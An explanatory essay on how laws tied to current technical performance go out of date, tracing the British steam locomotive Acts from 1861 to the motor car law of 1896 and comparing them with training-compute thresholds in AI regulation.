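# How rules tied to current technical performance age, from early motor cars to AI thresholds

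## What it means to tie a rule to present technical performance

Laws that regulate machines often include a figure suited to the machines of the day. In 1865 the British Parliament limited steam engines on country roads to 4 miles per hour. In October 2023 an executive order by President Joe Biden, since revoked, required companies to notify the US government if they were developing an AI model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The engines of 1865 were heavy machines for haulage and farm work, and no known training run in 2023 had reached 10^26 operations. A *performance-anchored rule* takes its scope or its limit from a level of technical performance current when lawmakers wrote it. Such a rule is easy to apply, but it ages because the figure stays the same while engineers keep changing the machines.

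Most of these rules use a threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by an expert group that Governor Gavin Newsom convened, describes a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity with a fixed value and gives closer scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. US banks with $250 billion or more in assets, for instance, face heightened supervision from the Federal Reserve. The group concedes that every threshold has a weakness, because most risks rise continuously while the law sets a single cutoff.

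### What a rule can be fixed to

Lawmakers can tie a rule to an absolute number, a category of machine, a position relative to the best current technology, a test of ability, or harmful effects or conduct.

The simplest way to tie a rule to present technical performance is to set an absolute number, such as 4 miles per hour or 10^26 operations. Two people who time the same engine will agree on whether it broke the limit, and the number stays the same until someone with authority amends it.

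Rules that use categories instead of numbers also rest on assumptions about performance. Such rules include the law schools' standard example, "No vehicles in the park", and a requirement that every new car carry anti-lock brakes. The legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, points out that traffic rules limit how fast people may drive but not how high, because the people who wrote them assumed that cars stay on the ground. The US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 rested on an assumption that failed. Congress wanted copyright owners to be compensated for digital copying and wrote the Act around digital tape. Copying then moved to the internet, and the owners got nothing under the Act for the vast amount of copying there.

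A relative anchor moves with the field. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, counts a general-purpose system as frontier AI if it is at most a year behind the best systems of the day across a wide range of benchmarks, or standard tests. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) notes that the British government first defined frontier AI by reference to "today's most advanced models" and later dropped "today's", a word that can decide whether a definition moves. A relative anchor doesn't need updating, but a model can fall out of scope just because rivals overtook it, even though it still has whatever dangerous abilities it had before.

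A test of ability measures what a machine can do under set conditions. Bennett Moses's example is a rule that every car must stop from a given speed within a given distance on a road under a given depth of water. Such a rule treats anti-lock brakes and any rival design equally. The equivalent in AI is a capability threshold, a level of tested ability at which safeguards apply. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, ties specific model abilities to specific safety measures. Tests also age. Bennett Moses imagines a car with poor brakes that bounces harmlessly off whatever it hits, which would fail the stopping test but still serve the purpose of saving lives.

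Finally, a rule can target the harm itself. As Bennett Moses observed in an earlier article, *Adapting the Law to Technological Change* (2003), it is murder to kill with bare hands or with a newly designed device, so most inventions need no law of their own. Such a rule can also set a numerical limit. US aviation authorities, for example, hold that failures preventing safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours.

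In 1893, Congress regulated railway equipment to reduce deaths among railway workers. Only 16,287 of the 94,787 new freight cars in the United States in 1890 had train brakes, and the 1893 Act made certain safety equipment compulsory. This history complicates the view of some writers that AI law should rest on effects alone. Brookings' *History's message about regulating AI* supports that view with the example of railways, arguing that governments regulated rates and worker safety but left the tracks and switches alone.

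Bennett Moses shows how a rule can move from specifying a technology to stating a purpose. Her example starts with a rule about anti-lock brakes, then moves to one about stopping distance, one about harmful collisions, and finally "All must act so as to preserve human life". That last rule would never go out of date, but no car maker would design a safer car because of it. Koessler and colleagues find the same trade-off in AI. They consider limits on estimated risk more principled than capability thresholds, but find the estimates too unreliable to base decisions on. They therefore recommend that companies use risk limits to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on those thresholds to make decisions.

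### How one number errs in both directions

A rule is over-inclusive when it covers things that do not pose the risk it was meant to address, and under-inclusive when it misses things that do. Bennett Moses illustrates both with a ban on vehicles that drive through a park. The ban would keep out a hypothetical "bubble car" that makes no noise or pollution and hurts nobody, but it might not cover a "hover car" that roars overhead.

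A single number can make a rule too strict in some cases and too lax in others. Suppose a legislature worries about the force of collisions and, with ten-ton steam engines in mind, limits every vehicle with an engine to 4 miles per hour. A moving vehicle's energy grows with its weight and with the square of its speed, so in rough units the ten-ton engine at the limit has an energy of 10 × 4², or 160. A one-ton car at 12 miles per hour has an energy of 1 × 12², or 144. The law forbids the car to go that fast even though it is less dangerous by this measure, and allows a twenty-ton engine at 4 miles per hour, which has an energy of 320.

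Changing the limit does not help. If the legislature raises it to 12 to allow the car, the ten-ton engine may also travel at 12, and its score rises to 1,440. Speed was a fair proxy for danger only while engines weighed about the same.

Lawmakers accept some error of this sort from the start, perhaps because they want a rule that is easy to follow or need a compromise to pass anything. Bennett Moses argues that errors caused by later inventions are different in kind, since nobody chose them. The drafters balanced clarity against accuracy for the technology they knew, and a new technology upsets that balance. Critics can then fault lawmakers for reacting slowly, but not necessarily for drafting badly.

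### Training compute and algorithmic efficiency

To train an AI model, developers pass large amounts of data through a program with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and the training procedure keeps changing those numbers until the model performs well. A FLOP, short for floating-point operation, is one arithmetic step, and *training compute* is the total number of FLOP in the whole process. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100, a common AI chip of that period, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that rate, ten thousand A100s would take about a year to perform 10^26 FLOP. Training compute is different from a chip's speed, which engineers measure in FLOP per second.

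There is some dispute about what belongs in the total. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the one large run that produces the basic model. Under a recital of the EU's AI Act (an explanatory passage before the articles), the total also includes fine-tuning (later training that refines the model) and generating synthetic training data.

Training compute appeals to lawmakers largely because developers can estimate it before training begins, from the model's design and the amount of data. They already do this because so much money is at stake. Heim and Koessler put the chip rental for a 10^26 run at roughly $70 million in 2024. A government can therefore impose duties that apply during training, such as protecting the model against theft. A model's ability can be measured only once the model exists, and its number of users only after release. The California group notes that it is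 hard to demand careful handling of training data from a developer who learns after deployment that the law applied.

Outsiders can also check compute. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, stress that large-scale training is difficult to hide because it often needs thousands of specialised chips in a data centre with a heavy power supply. The companies that rent out the chips can confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the customer's code or data. The California group warns against letting businesses judge for themselves whether a rule covers them, as they did under an earlier AI rule in New York, where visible compliance was rare.

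Lawmakers care about risk, which compute measures only indirectly. More compute tends to lower a model's error in training, lower error tends to go with greater ability, and greater ability with greater risk. Heim and Koessler stress that each link is loose, and they call compute "a very crude proxy" for risk. They would use it as a first filter to pick out the models that regulators should examine more closely, and use other evidence to decide which safeguards a model needs. The California group takes much the same view.

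A fixed compute threshold corresponds to more capability over time because researchers keep finding better training methods. These raise *algorithmic efficiency*, the amount of capability that a given quantity of training compute yields. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) draws on an estimate, based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, though the 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, at 4.5 to 14.3 months. At the estimated rate, performance that took 10^26 FLOP to reach would take 10^25 about 28 months later.

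*The Closing Window* (2026) gives a wider range of estimates, in which the compute needed for the same capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A tenfold fall takes about 25 months at the slowest rate and less than seven at the fastest. A regulator who wanted to lower a threshold on a timetable would have to pick a rate within that range.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5 likely took less training compute than the earlier GPT-4.5, yet it outperforms GPT-4.5 on a range of benchmarks. If risk rises with ability, a compute threshold set between the two would misclassify at least one of them. It would wrongly cover GPT-4.5 if neither model is dangerous, miss GPT-5 if both are, and get both wrong if only GPT-5 is.

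Meanwhile, the number of operations a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubles about every 2.1 years, according to a finding cited by Heim and Koessler. Over time, smaller organisations can therefore afford to cross a fixed compute threshold, some of them perhaps with models that pose little danger. Heim and Koessler conclude that it is not obvious which way the threshold should move. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, while the growing number of organisations above it, and any evidence that their models are safer than people feared, are reasons to raise it.

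### Rules, standards and the pacing problem

Lawyers distinguish rules, such as "no faster than 4 miles per hour", from standards, such as "no faster than is safe". In *Rules Versus Standards*, an economic analysis, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes them by timing. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, while a court gives a standard its content afterwards. Rules typically take more work to create, but standards take more work to use, because every driver has to guess what a judge would call safe and every judge has to work it out again. People are also more likely to follow a rule when they can easily find out what it requires.

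Kaplow separates this question from how detailed a law is. A rule could set a different speed for each weight of engine and so avoid the mistakes in the collision example, but it would take more work to draft. The work of settling a rule's content is useful only while that content stays right. If technical change soon makes it wrong, lawmakers must repeat the work or live with a bad rule. A court that applies "no faster than is safe" can take account of better brakes without an amendment to the law.

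Scholars use the term *pacing problem* for the widening gap between the speed of technical change and the speed of legal change. The gap exists partly because laws are drafted as if present conditions were permanent. In 1990 Congress scaled its penalties for smog to the ozone standard then in force, 0.12 parts per million averaged over an hour, although the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to review that standard every five years. The agency changed both the level and the form of the standard in 1997, the penalties no longer made sense, and years of litigation followed. Institutions are also slow, and lawmakers rarely return to a subject quickly. In 1958 Congress banned any food additive that caused cancer in animals, at a time when scientists thought carcinogens were rare. Researchers soon found that about half of all chemicals could cause cancer in animal tests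 at very high doses, yet Congress did not relax the ban until 1996, and then only for pesticide residues.

Bennett Moses lists four problems that new technology can bring: a need for special laws, uncertainty about how existing law applies, rules that cover too much or too little, and rules that become obsolete. She is skeptical of the image of law and technology in a race, which treats each as a single thing at a measurable stage of progress. Many inventions, such as the electric can opener, need no legal response.

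Obsolescence has three causes in her account. People may abandon the conduct that a rule governs, as they gave up digital tape. New devices may make a rule too expensive to enforce, as when drivers buy radar detectors. Or the facts that justified the rule may change, which is what usually happens to rules tied to current technical performance. Her example is fencing law on the American cattle range. To keep the range open for herds, some states let farmers recover for damage by straying cattle only if they had put up a proper fence. Then barbed wire made it cheap to fence large tracts of land, farmers did so, and the laws no longer kept the range open.

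She doubts that better wording can prevent this, because a drafter can be fair to every braking system on the market and still know nothing about future ones. She looks instead to administrative agencies, courts and law reform commissions, which can revise or reinterpret a rule after it is enacted.

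## British law for steam engines on roads, 1861 to 1878

Between 1861 and 1878 the British Parliament passed three Acts about "locomotives", which in these statutes meant self-propelled vehicles on ordinary roads. The second, the Locomotives Act 1865, is now known as the Red Flag Act because it required someone to walk ahead of every engine with a red flag. The Acts still applied to motorists in the 1890s, but Parliament had written them for steam engines that hauled waggons and worked on farms.

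### Traction engines and the earlier steam carriages

The usual engine on the roads of 1860 was a traction engine, which moved under its own steam and pulled loads at about the pace of a cart-horse. In 1858, after a week of ploughing, one hauled seventeen tons from London to Thetford at roughly three and a half miles per hour, according to *Steam Traction on Common Roads, &c*, a newspaper item in the Papers Past archive. Farmers also used such engines to thresh, and an engine that served several farms had to travel between them by road. Traction engines could go faster without a load. An 1865 article in Charles Dickens's magazine, available at Dickens Journals Online, described an engine at Woolwich Dockyard that dragged a boiler of nearly thirty tons and then ran about the yard at ten miles per hour.

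Lighter and faster steam vehicles had appeared and disappeared a generation earlier. In the 1830s several inventors ran steam carriages for passengers. One by Goldsworthy Gurney ran four times a day between Gloucester and Cheltenham, covering the nine miles in a little under an hour. Walter Hancock's coach carried Londoners at 15 to 20 miles per hour, according to Solicitors Journal. John Agnew (2020), in a history of the 1865 Act, cites a press report that Hancock made 158 trips and carried 2,980 passengers in about a month of 1836. A Commons committee had reported in 1831 that such carriages could average ten miles per hour with twelve or fourteen passengers, and that one might weigh under three tons with its engine, fuel and water.

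None of these services lasted. The road authorities charged heavy tolls, somebody laid rough stones deep enough on the Cheltenham road to disable Gurney's machinery, and operators struggled with weight and with finding water. Wear was still a problem forty years later. *Steam Locomotion on Common Roads*, an engineers' paper of 1872–73, reports that mud and dust forced the owners of a passenger engine in Edinburgh to renew all its joints and brasses within three or four months. Parliament set no national speed limit until 1861, so speed limits cannot explain why the steam carriages of the 1830s disappeared.

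These laws might help to explain why nobody revived steam carriages. Around 1860 the Earl of Caithness drove a 1.5-ton steam carriage about 150 miles through the Scottish Highlands, reaching 18 miles per hour on one stretch. He later debated the 1865 Bill in the House of Lords.

### The Act of 1861

Engine makers and farmers who used steam wanted legislation that would give them a secure right to use the roads. Many main roads were turnpikes, toll roads run by local trusts, and some trusts could charge an engine so much that nobody would run one. The preamble to the Locomotive Act 1861 called such tolls "prohibitory" and described engines as "likely to become common". Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, shows that an MP named Garnett had introduced similar Bills in 1859 and 1860. The 1861 Act replaced the old tolls with uniform ones and set national rules for operating engines.

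The rules in the 1861 Act were fairly loose. Section 11 set speed limits of 10 miles per hour on the open road and 5 in towns and villages. Section 9 required a crew of two, plus a third person if the engine pulled more than two waggons. Engines wider than seven feet or heavier than twelve tons needed special permission.

Section 5 of the 1861 Act turned out to matter more than the speed limits. It let a Secretary of State, in practice the Home Secretary, ban engines or restrict their use wherever they seemed dangerous or inconvenient to the public. Local opponents applied for orders under it from 1862. According to Hansard, the Home Secretary, Sir George Grey, explained in April 1865 that he had never banned engines outright but had restricted them in several districts to the night, generally from ten or eleven in the evening until six or seven in the morning. Agnew found that these orders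 prevented steam ploughs from going by road from one field to the next in daylight. In at least two districts a local minority obtained the order, reportedly with the chief constable's support.

### How the red flag came into the 1865 Act

The 1865 Bill was the engine owners' answer to these orders. Hansard gives its purpose as regulating locomotives "for agricultural and other purposes". It reports that the Earl of Hardwicke, presenting the Bill to the Lords, argued that the orders had almost entirely stopped a valuable means of haulage. The Bill abolished the Home Secretary's power and raised the maximum size to nine feet and fourteen tons. In return, the speed limits fell to 4 and 2 miles per hour and the crew rose to three, with one of them out in front. This was probably a good exchange for the owners, because they gave up speed that a loaded engine seldom reached and could again run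 their engines in the daytime.

Opponents saw the Bill as loosening the law. The Earl of Carnarvon, who thought the Home Secretary's power was one of the best safeguards in the 1861 Act, called the Bill "a dangerous measure" in a later exchange recorded in Hansard.

The red flag was a late addition to the Bill. In the Commons, members argued at length about how far ahead of the engine the walker should be. One wanted 100 yards, another wanted the walker immediately in front, and a third pointed out that near a town the driver would often lose sight of anyone 100 yards off. They voted by 90 to 32 to replace "not less than" sixty yards with "not more than", and by 73 to 35 to keep sixty. When the Bill reached the Lords in May, it still required the walker to signal by hand. Carnarvon objected that "not more than" would allow the walker to be only five yards ahead, and persuaded Hardwicke to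 send the Bill to a select committee. The Act as passed in July required a distance of "not less than Sixty Yards" and "a Red Flag constantly displayed". The flag must therefore have been added during the later stages in the Lords, probably in that committee.

| | 1861 | 1865 | 1878 (England) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on open roads | 10 mph | 4 mph | 4 mph |
| Limit in towns and villages | 5 mph | 2 mph | 2 mph |
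| Minimum crew | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Person walking ahead | none | at least 60 yards, with red flag | at least 20 yards, no flag |
| Largest engine without special permission | 7 feet, 12 tons | 9 feet, 14 tons | 9 feet, 14 tons |
| Who could restrict hours | Home Secretary | town authorities | counties and larger boroughs |

### What Parliament was afraid of

Horses came up in debate more than any other subject. A frightened horse could throw its rider or overturn a carriage, and Grey told the Commons that fatal accidents had happened. Members disagreed about how often engines were to blame. Wykeham Martin had a certificate from the authorities in Rochester and Chatham that engines had used their narrow streets for seven years without an accident. Caithness claimed to have driven the length of the Highlands without frightening any horses, though the magazine account of the journey mentions one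 or two. Most of the working rules in the 1865 Act deal with this danger. Drivers could not sound the whistle or open the cylinder taps in sight of a horse, they had to stop when anyone with a horse raised a hand, and the walker had to help horses past.

An MP named Fellowes said that an engine nine feet wide would block a lane of twelve or fourteen feet, and proposed keeping engines off any road less than twenty feet wide. Sir William Miles replied that this would keep engines out of Devon and Somerset, and the Commons rejected the proposal.

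Members also feared for the roads and bridges. Greenwood complained that small ratepayers would pay for the repairs, and Hansard shows that he tried to stop the Bill at its third reading. Landowners who had watched engines at work disagreed about the damage. In an 1871 Hansard debate, Lord Kinnaird said that the engines' broad wheels improved a road by rolling it, while the Earl of Kimberley had often heard complaints of "utter ruin". Henley asked in 1865 why the framers had chosen nine feet and fourteen tons when so many country bridges were weak, but Hansard records no answer.

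The rules of 1865 were mostly sensible for a traction engine. Walking pace was close to its working speed, the crew could stop it quickly at that pace, and a person on foot could calm a horse before the engine arrived. Ayrton, a London MP, made the best objection, suggesting that ten miles per hour might be better than two in London because a slow engine obstructs a busy street for longer.

### Railways, horse owners and the restrictions

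Some writers say that railway companies and the horse trade got these restrictions passed to keep out a competitor. There is decent evidence of obstruction in the 1830s. Tolls and stones on the road hindered Gurney's service, and in 1833 a court found an omnibus driver guilty of wantonly damaging Hancock's carriage. The motive is uncertain even in Gurney's case. Agnew suggests the trust on his road may have feared damage to the surface, or the loss of the horse-traffic tolls that paid for the road's upkeep. An MP told the Commons in 1877 that road trustees near Glasgow had covered the road with broken stone to defeat another steam carriage, until the boiler burst and killed the passengers.

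The identifiable opponents of road engines in the 1860s were mainly people worried about their horses and lanes, including landed peers. Lord Kinnaird, who owned two traction engines, told the Lords that one peer had threatened to take the farm from any tenant who used an engine near a road. No speaker in the Commons committee or the Lords second reading in 1865 defended railways or coaching firms. Agnew credits the 1865 Act to campaigning against the daytime bans, so the best-documented lobby behind it favoured engines.

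Railway directors could have voted in their own interests without the debates showing it. But engines also brought the railways traffic from places off the line, and in 1871 the Earl of Dunmore recommended them to colliery owners who could not get enough railway trucks. The evidence of self-interest is stronger for bridge owners. The trade journal Commercial Motor later complained that some local authorities put notices on nearly all their bridges, and that private companies used the same clause to keep engines away as far as they could.

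### The Act of 1878

The 1865 Act did not fully end the daytime bans, because it let town authorities set the hours for engines in their streets. Within months Cambridge, Dover, Stoke-upon-Trent and others had made new orders. One ban reported in Hampshire in 1868 ran from 7 a.m. to 8 p.m. in summer.

Meanwhile the flag requirement lost support. Dunmore's Bill of 1871 would have abolished it and raised the speed limits to 8 miles per hour in the country and 4 in towns. Dunmore said the flag frightened horses that might otherwise have passed the engine quietly, and the Earl of Morley agreed, though he wanted the Bill examined further. Engines held to low speeds also built up excess steam and released it noisily. When a select committee took evidence in 1873, even hostile witnesses admitted that horses soon got used to engines, though one MP later pointed out that twelve of the fifteen witnesses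 had an interest in making or promoting them.

Colonel Chaplin introduced another Bill in 1877. According to Hansard, he argued that mechanical science moved so fast that no law on the subject could last for all time without revision. He gave the example of the 1861 rules on the wheels an engine must have. Makers had since improved wheels greatly, he said, so owners had to choose between breaking the law and using wheels that did needless damage to the road. Other members found the Bill crude and thought the Government should take up the subject. One mocked its substitute for the flag, a red hat-band with the word "Locomotive" on it.

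In England, the Highways and Locomotives (Amendment) Act 1878 ended the requirement for the person walking ahead of an engine to carry a flag, and reduced the distance they had to keep ahead to twenty yards. Scotland had its own amending Act the same year. Counties and larger boroughs could close their roads to engines for up to eight consecutive hours a day, much shorter than the old daytime bans, and could keep them off dangerous bridges. Counties could also charge up to £10 a year for a licence, except for engines used only on farms. Parliament rewrote the wheel rules as well, but kept the speed limits and the required crew of three.

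Parliament left them alone even though it regularly had the chance to reconsider them. The 1865 Act had an early form of sunset clause, so it would expire on a set date unless lawmakers renewed it. In 1871 Earl Grey urged the Lords to refuse renewal if Dunmore's Bill failed. Parliament renewed the Act anyway, and the 1878 changes were to last only as long as the Act did.

### Errors in the popular story

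The Red Flag Act came about twenty years before the practical motor car, which dates from the mid-1880s. Modern retellings often mistakenly treat the Act as Parliament's response to the car.

Britain already had speed limits of 10 and 5 miles per hour in 1861, although an entry by John Osborne on a Dickinson College history site repeats the claim that the 1865 limits were the first in the world. The 1865 Act made the law stricter on speed and crew but relaxed the rules on size and daytime travel.

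The national requirement for a red flag ended in 1878. The most common mistake is to date its end to 1896. Mental Floss' *Ridiculous U.K. Traffic Laws of Yore* says the laws were not relaxed until 1896, and describes motorists tearing up a red flag that November to celebrate. Some counties went on demanding a flag after 1878 through byelaws that exceeded their powers, which may be one source of the confusion. The article is right about the other restrictions, because a motorist in 1895 still needed a crew of three, with one on foot, and could not legally exceed 4 miles per hour. Heavy engines were still subject to limits of 4 and 2 miles per hour in 1916, according to Commercial Motor's *The Law of Locomotives*.

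### One category for every engine

The 1865 Act's broad definition caused problems later. Its rules applied to "Every Locomotive propelled by Steam or any other than Animal Power", whatever the engine's weight or fuel, so they also covered machines that nobody had yet built. The Act's speed limits, however, suited loaded traction engines. When motor cars arrived, the Act therefore limited them to a traction engine's pace. A rule tied to current performance but narrower in scope would not have applied to them.

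Parliament could have set different rules for light and heavy engines, since it had already done so for wheels. Section 3 of the 1861 Act let an engine of up to three tons that pulled nothing run on tyres three inches wide, and required another inch for each additional ton. The 1831 committee had reported that a steam carriage might weigh less than three tons. When Parliament created a separate class of light locomotives in 1896, it set the weight limit at three tons.

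Caithness's carriage shows that the single category was too broad. The law forbade the carriage to travel at ten miles per hour but allowed a fourteen-ton engine to travel at four, although by the rough measure of weight times the square of speed the carriage scored 150 and the engine 224. The writer in Dickens's magazine saw the problem at once, concluding in 1865 that steam omnibuses were "out of the question now" because two miles per hour would not suit even the slowest of passengers.

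Few people had a light steam vehicle in the 1860s, so few complained about the law. In the 1877 debate, one MP hoped light passenger engines would soon travel the roads at nine or ten miles per hour, and asked Parliament not to set a rigid rule about speed. In 1878 Parliament kept the limits of 4 and 2 miles per hour for every vehicle not pulled by an animal.

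## The motor car and the campaign to change the law, 1885 to 1896

Karl Benz built his first petrol three-wheeler in Germany in 1885, seven years after the British Parliament had last revised its locomotive laws. By the early 1890s French and German firms were selling petrol cars to private buyers. Many of these cars weighed less than a ton, but British law treated them as "locomotives", the same as a fourteen-ton traction engine. Parliament created a separate class for them in 1896, after two governments had introduced bills and motorists had campaigned for about a year.

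### A light car under the engine rules

In September 1895 Sir David Salomons, a wealthy amateur engineer and the mayor of Tunbridge Wells, imported a Peugeot from France. It weighed 13 hundredweight, about two-thirds of a ton. *Like a Horseless Carriage* (Sale, 1996) puts its price at £270, its average speed at 8 miles per hour and its top speed at 15. On a British road it had to keep to the engine limits of 4 and 2 miles per hour and needed a crew of three, one of them walking in front. By the rough measure of weight times the square of speed, the Peugeot would have come to about 146 even at its top speed, against 224 for a fourteen-ton engine at 4 miles per hour.

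These rules made ordinary journeys impractical. In July 1895 Evelyn Ellis, a baron's son who had brought a Panhard car over from France, drove 56 miles from Hampshire to Buckinghamshire. At the legal speed the trip would have taken at least fourteen hours, and somebody would have had to walk the whole way. According to Hansard, George Shaw Lefevre, the minister in charge of the Local Government Board, which supervised local councils, had told the Commons in June that an owner could also need a separate £10 licence for each county.

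Owners also could not argue that the old Acts were never meant for them. Hansard reports that Lord Harris, who presented the 1896 bill to the Lords, called the definition of a locomotive the most serious obstacle. The courts had applied it to any vehicle not moved by a horse or a man's legs, so even someone riding a motor tricycle needed three people in attendance.

Harris said the walker went 40 yards ahead with a flag, but Parliament had dropped the flag in 1878 and set the distance at 20 yards. Henry Chaplin, who succeeded Shaw Lefevre at the Board, gave the correct distance in the Commons but still included the flag. According to Hansard, he also said that locomotives could use the roads for only eight hours in twenty-four, whereas the 1878 Act let counties close their roads to them for up to eight. So the belief that the national flag rule lasted until 1896 goes back at least to the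 ministers who asked Parliament to change the law.

### The first bill and the first fines

In May 1895 the MP Dadabhai Naoroji asked the government whether it would allow the electric and petrol vehicles that ran freely in Paris. According to Hansard, Shaw Lefevre promised a bill, and on 17 June he introduced a single-clause bill that exempted vehicles of up to two tons from the Locomotive Acts if they did not haul anything. He told the Commons that a petrol carriage had just won a trial run between Paris and Bordeaux at 15 miles per hour, and that such carriages frightened horses no more than ordinary traffic did.

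Shaw Lefevre had wanted a fuller bill, but the County Councils Association, whose members paid for many of the roads, asked for more time to consult. The short bill was due for its second reading a week later, but the Liberal government resigned before then and the bill lapsed.

Ellis made his drive a few weeks later. The Science Museum Group, which holds his car, calls it the first car imported into England, though a motorist named Hewetson seems to have received a Benz from Germany in November 1894. No police officer stopped Ellis. He went on driving in many parts of the country and tried to provoke the authorities into prosecuting him, but they would not.

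John Henry Knight had less luck with the small petrol car he had built in Farnham, which weighed under five hundredweight and had an engine of little more than one horsepower. Police stopped the car while his assistant, James Pullinger, was driving. Grace's Guide's *Timeline*, part of an online encyclopedia of British industry, dates the stop to 17 October 1895 and the prosecution to 31 October. The magistrates fined both men for using a locomotive without a licence, by most accounts half a crown each plus costs. The fines were small, but they showed that a British builder could not legally test a car on the road unless it met the rules for locomotives.

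Prosecutions continued after Parliament passed the new Act, which became law on 14 August 1896 but did not take effect until 14 November. According to Grace's Guide, a motoring magazine reported on 29 August that Walter Bersey, an electrical engineer, had received a summons for driving a motor car in Parliament Square.

### Campaigners with and without money at stake

Salomons got the idea for an exhibition from a Paris motor show he visited in December 1894, which had nine vehicles from four manufacturers. His own exhibition, at Tunbridge Wells on 15 October 1895, had five: his Peugeot, Ellis's Panhard, a motor fire pump that Ellis also owned, a French motor tricycle, and a "steam horse", a small engine that pulled a carriage and dropped burning cinders. According to Country Life's *When was the world's first motor show held?*, none of them was British made. The drivers then took their vehicles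 out on the road at more than 4 miles per hour, and the police let them.

On 28 October Salomons wrote to the *Telegraph*, and on 10 December he held a meeting at the Cannon Street Hotel in London to found the Self-Propelled Traffic Association. Between 300 and 400 people came, according to Grace's Guide. *Sir David Salomons' Motor Stables* (Minnis, 2009) describes the association as the first motoring organisation in Britain. Sale reports that it sent 56,000 letters calling for a change in the law.

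Salomons does not seem to have stood to gain financially. He was rich, he experimented with electric vehicles at his own expense, and he hoped that cars would spare horses the work of pulling people. He wanted British firms to build the best carriage, but he wasn't selling one.

Harry Lawson, a promoter who had made his money in bicycles and company flotations, set up the British Motor Syndicate to buy up patents on motor vehicles. Jaguar Heritage's *Henry John Lawson* dates the syndicate to July 1895, with a capital of £150,000, and says its purpose was to gain control of the new industry. Grace's Guide puts its formation in November and reports that Lawson and two partners paid £35,000 for the assets of the Daimler Motor Syndicate, the British business built on Gottlieb Daimler's engines.

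By 1896 Lawson's syndicate claimed to own 70 patents. It paid dividends out of royalties from other companies that Lawson effectively controlled, and it apparently decided for itself what the licences were worth. But a licence to make cars could have little real value while nobody could legally drive one faster than walking pace. Lawson therefore needed a new law, and investors who believed one was coming. On 4 May 1896, eleven days after the Lords gave the bill its second reading, he registered his largest venture, the Great Horseless Carriage Company, with a nominal capital of £750,000.

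Several well-known campaigners joined that company's board. Grace's Guide, drawing on the prospectus, lists among the directors Ellis and Henry Sturmey, who edited *The Autocar*, a magazine launched in November 1895 that promoted motoring. Ellis had been driving and arguing for a change in the law well before he became a director, so money can't have been his only motive. But Sturmey was on Lawson's board while he edited the magazine's news of the bill in the summer of 1896.

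The campaign also split. Frederick Simms, the engineer who had brought the Daimler patents to Britain and had ridden with Ellis in July, helped Salomons found the Association. Simms and Salomons then fell out, according to Country Life, and in February 1896 Simms announced a rival body, the Motor Car Club. Grace's Guide records that Lawson subsidised the club and ran it from his Daimler office in Holborn. The club provided most of the campaign's spectacle, including an exhibition at the Imperial Institute. In the first half of 1896 Ellis took the Prince of Wales for a drive. The prince complained that Ellis was going too fast, but agreed to be patron of the exhibition.

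On the day the Act took effect, the club organised a celebratory run from London to Brighton. According to tradition, the Earl of Winchilsea, another director of the Great Horseless Carriage Company, tore up a red flag before the start. The best-known image of the law's repeal comes from an event that Lawson's club staged while he was selling shares in motor companies.

The lobbying deserves some of the credit that Sale and *Country Life* give it for changing the law, but the Liberal bill of June 1895 came before the Association, the club and *The Autocar*, and perhaps before Lawson's syndicate. Harris told the Lords that the 1896 bill was a legacy from the previous government, though he also said that both governments had come under pressure. Support did not depend on party. According to Hansard, five MPs brought in their own bill on the subject in February 1896, including Colonel Kenyon-Slaney,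 who had questioned Shaw Lefevre about the weight limit the year before.

The influence of interested parties is easier to see in the bill's details. Harris said he had heard from people ready to run electric omnibuses in London, which a two-ton limit would exclude. He also said that a motorist who drove on the Continent feared being fined for a puff of vapour no bigger than a cigarette's, because the bill banned all visible vapour. The final Act met both concerns by raising the weight limit, leaving batteries out of the calculation, and excusing vapour from "any temporary or accidental cause".

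### How the 1896 Act set its numbers

Both governments kept the old Acts but exempted a class of lighter vehicles from them. They had difficulty deciding how light a vehicle had to be. Harris admitted that the Board was "legislating somewhat in the dark", because Britain had no experience of such vehicles. The Board began with a limit of two tons because that would cover most of the vehicles then in use on the Continent. The new rule was therefore also tied to current technical performance, though officials had at least looked at the machines it was meant for.

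They had also asked hauliers what their vehicles weighed. An empty London omnibus weighed 1¾ tons, and the heaviest wagon in ordinary use in the streets weighed about 2¼ tons. Harris pointed out that these figures left out the horses, while the weight of a motor vehicle includes its engine. Adding 1½ tons for a pair of heavy horses brought the omnibus to 3¼ tons.

The Lords doubled the limit to four tons and let a light locomotive pull a trailer. When the bill reached the Commons in June 1896, MPs who spoke for the counties objected. Henry Hobhouse said that the County Councils Association had accepted two tons, but that four would allow vehicles able to carry another four or five. Arthur Humphreys Owen feared that an engine and trailer weighing four tons together might carry eight more, putting twelve tons on a country road with no limit on its speed. Parliament settled on a limit of three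 tons.

| | Liberal bill, June 1895 | Bill in the Lords, April 1896 | Bill in the Commons, June 1896 | Act, August 1896 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight limit, unladen | 2 tons | 2 tons | under 4 tons | under 3 tons |
| Trailer | none | none | one, under 4 tons together | one, up to 4 tons together |
| Speed limit in the text | none | none | none | 14 mph, or less if the Board chose |

Speed caused the sharpest disagreement. The government had meant to leave it to the Board's regulations and the existing offence of furious driving. On 30 July H. C. F. Luttrell, an MP from Devon, proposed a limit of 14 miles per hour. According to Hansard, he argued that policemen judged furious driving by how hard the horse was working. Someone could drive a fast horse at 12 miles per hour without trouble, while whipping a slow horse up to 10 looked like an offence. A car would run as smoothly at one speed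 as at another, so an officer used to judging horses would have nothing to go on.

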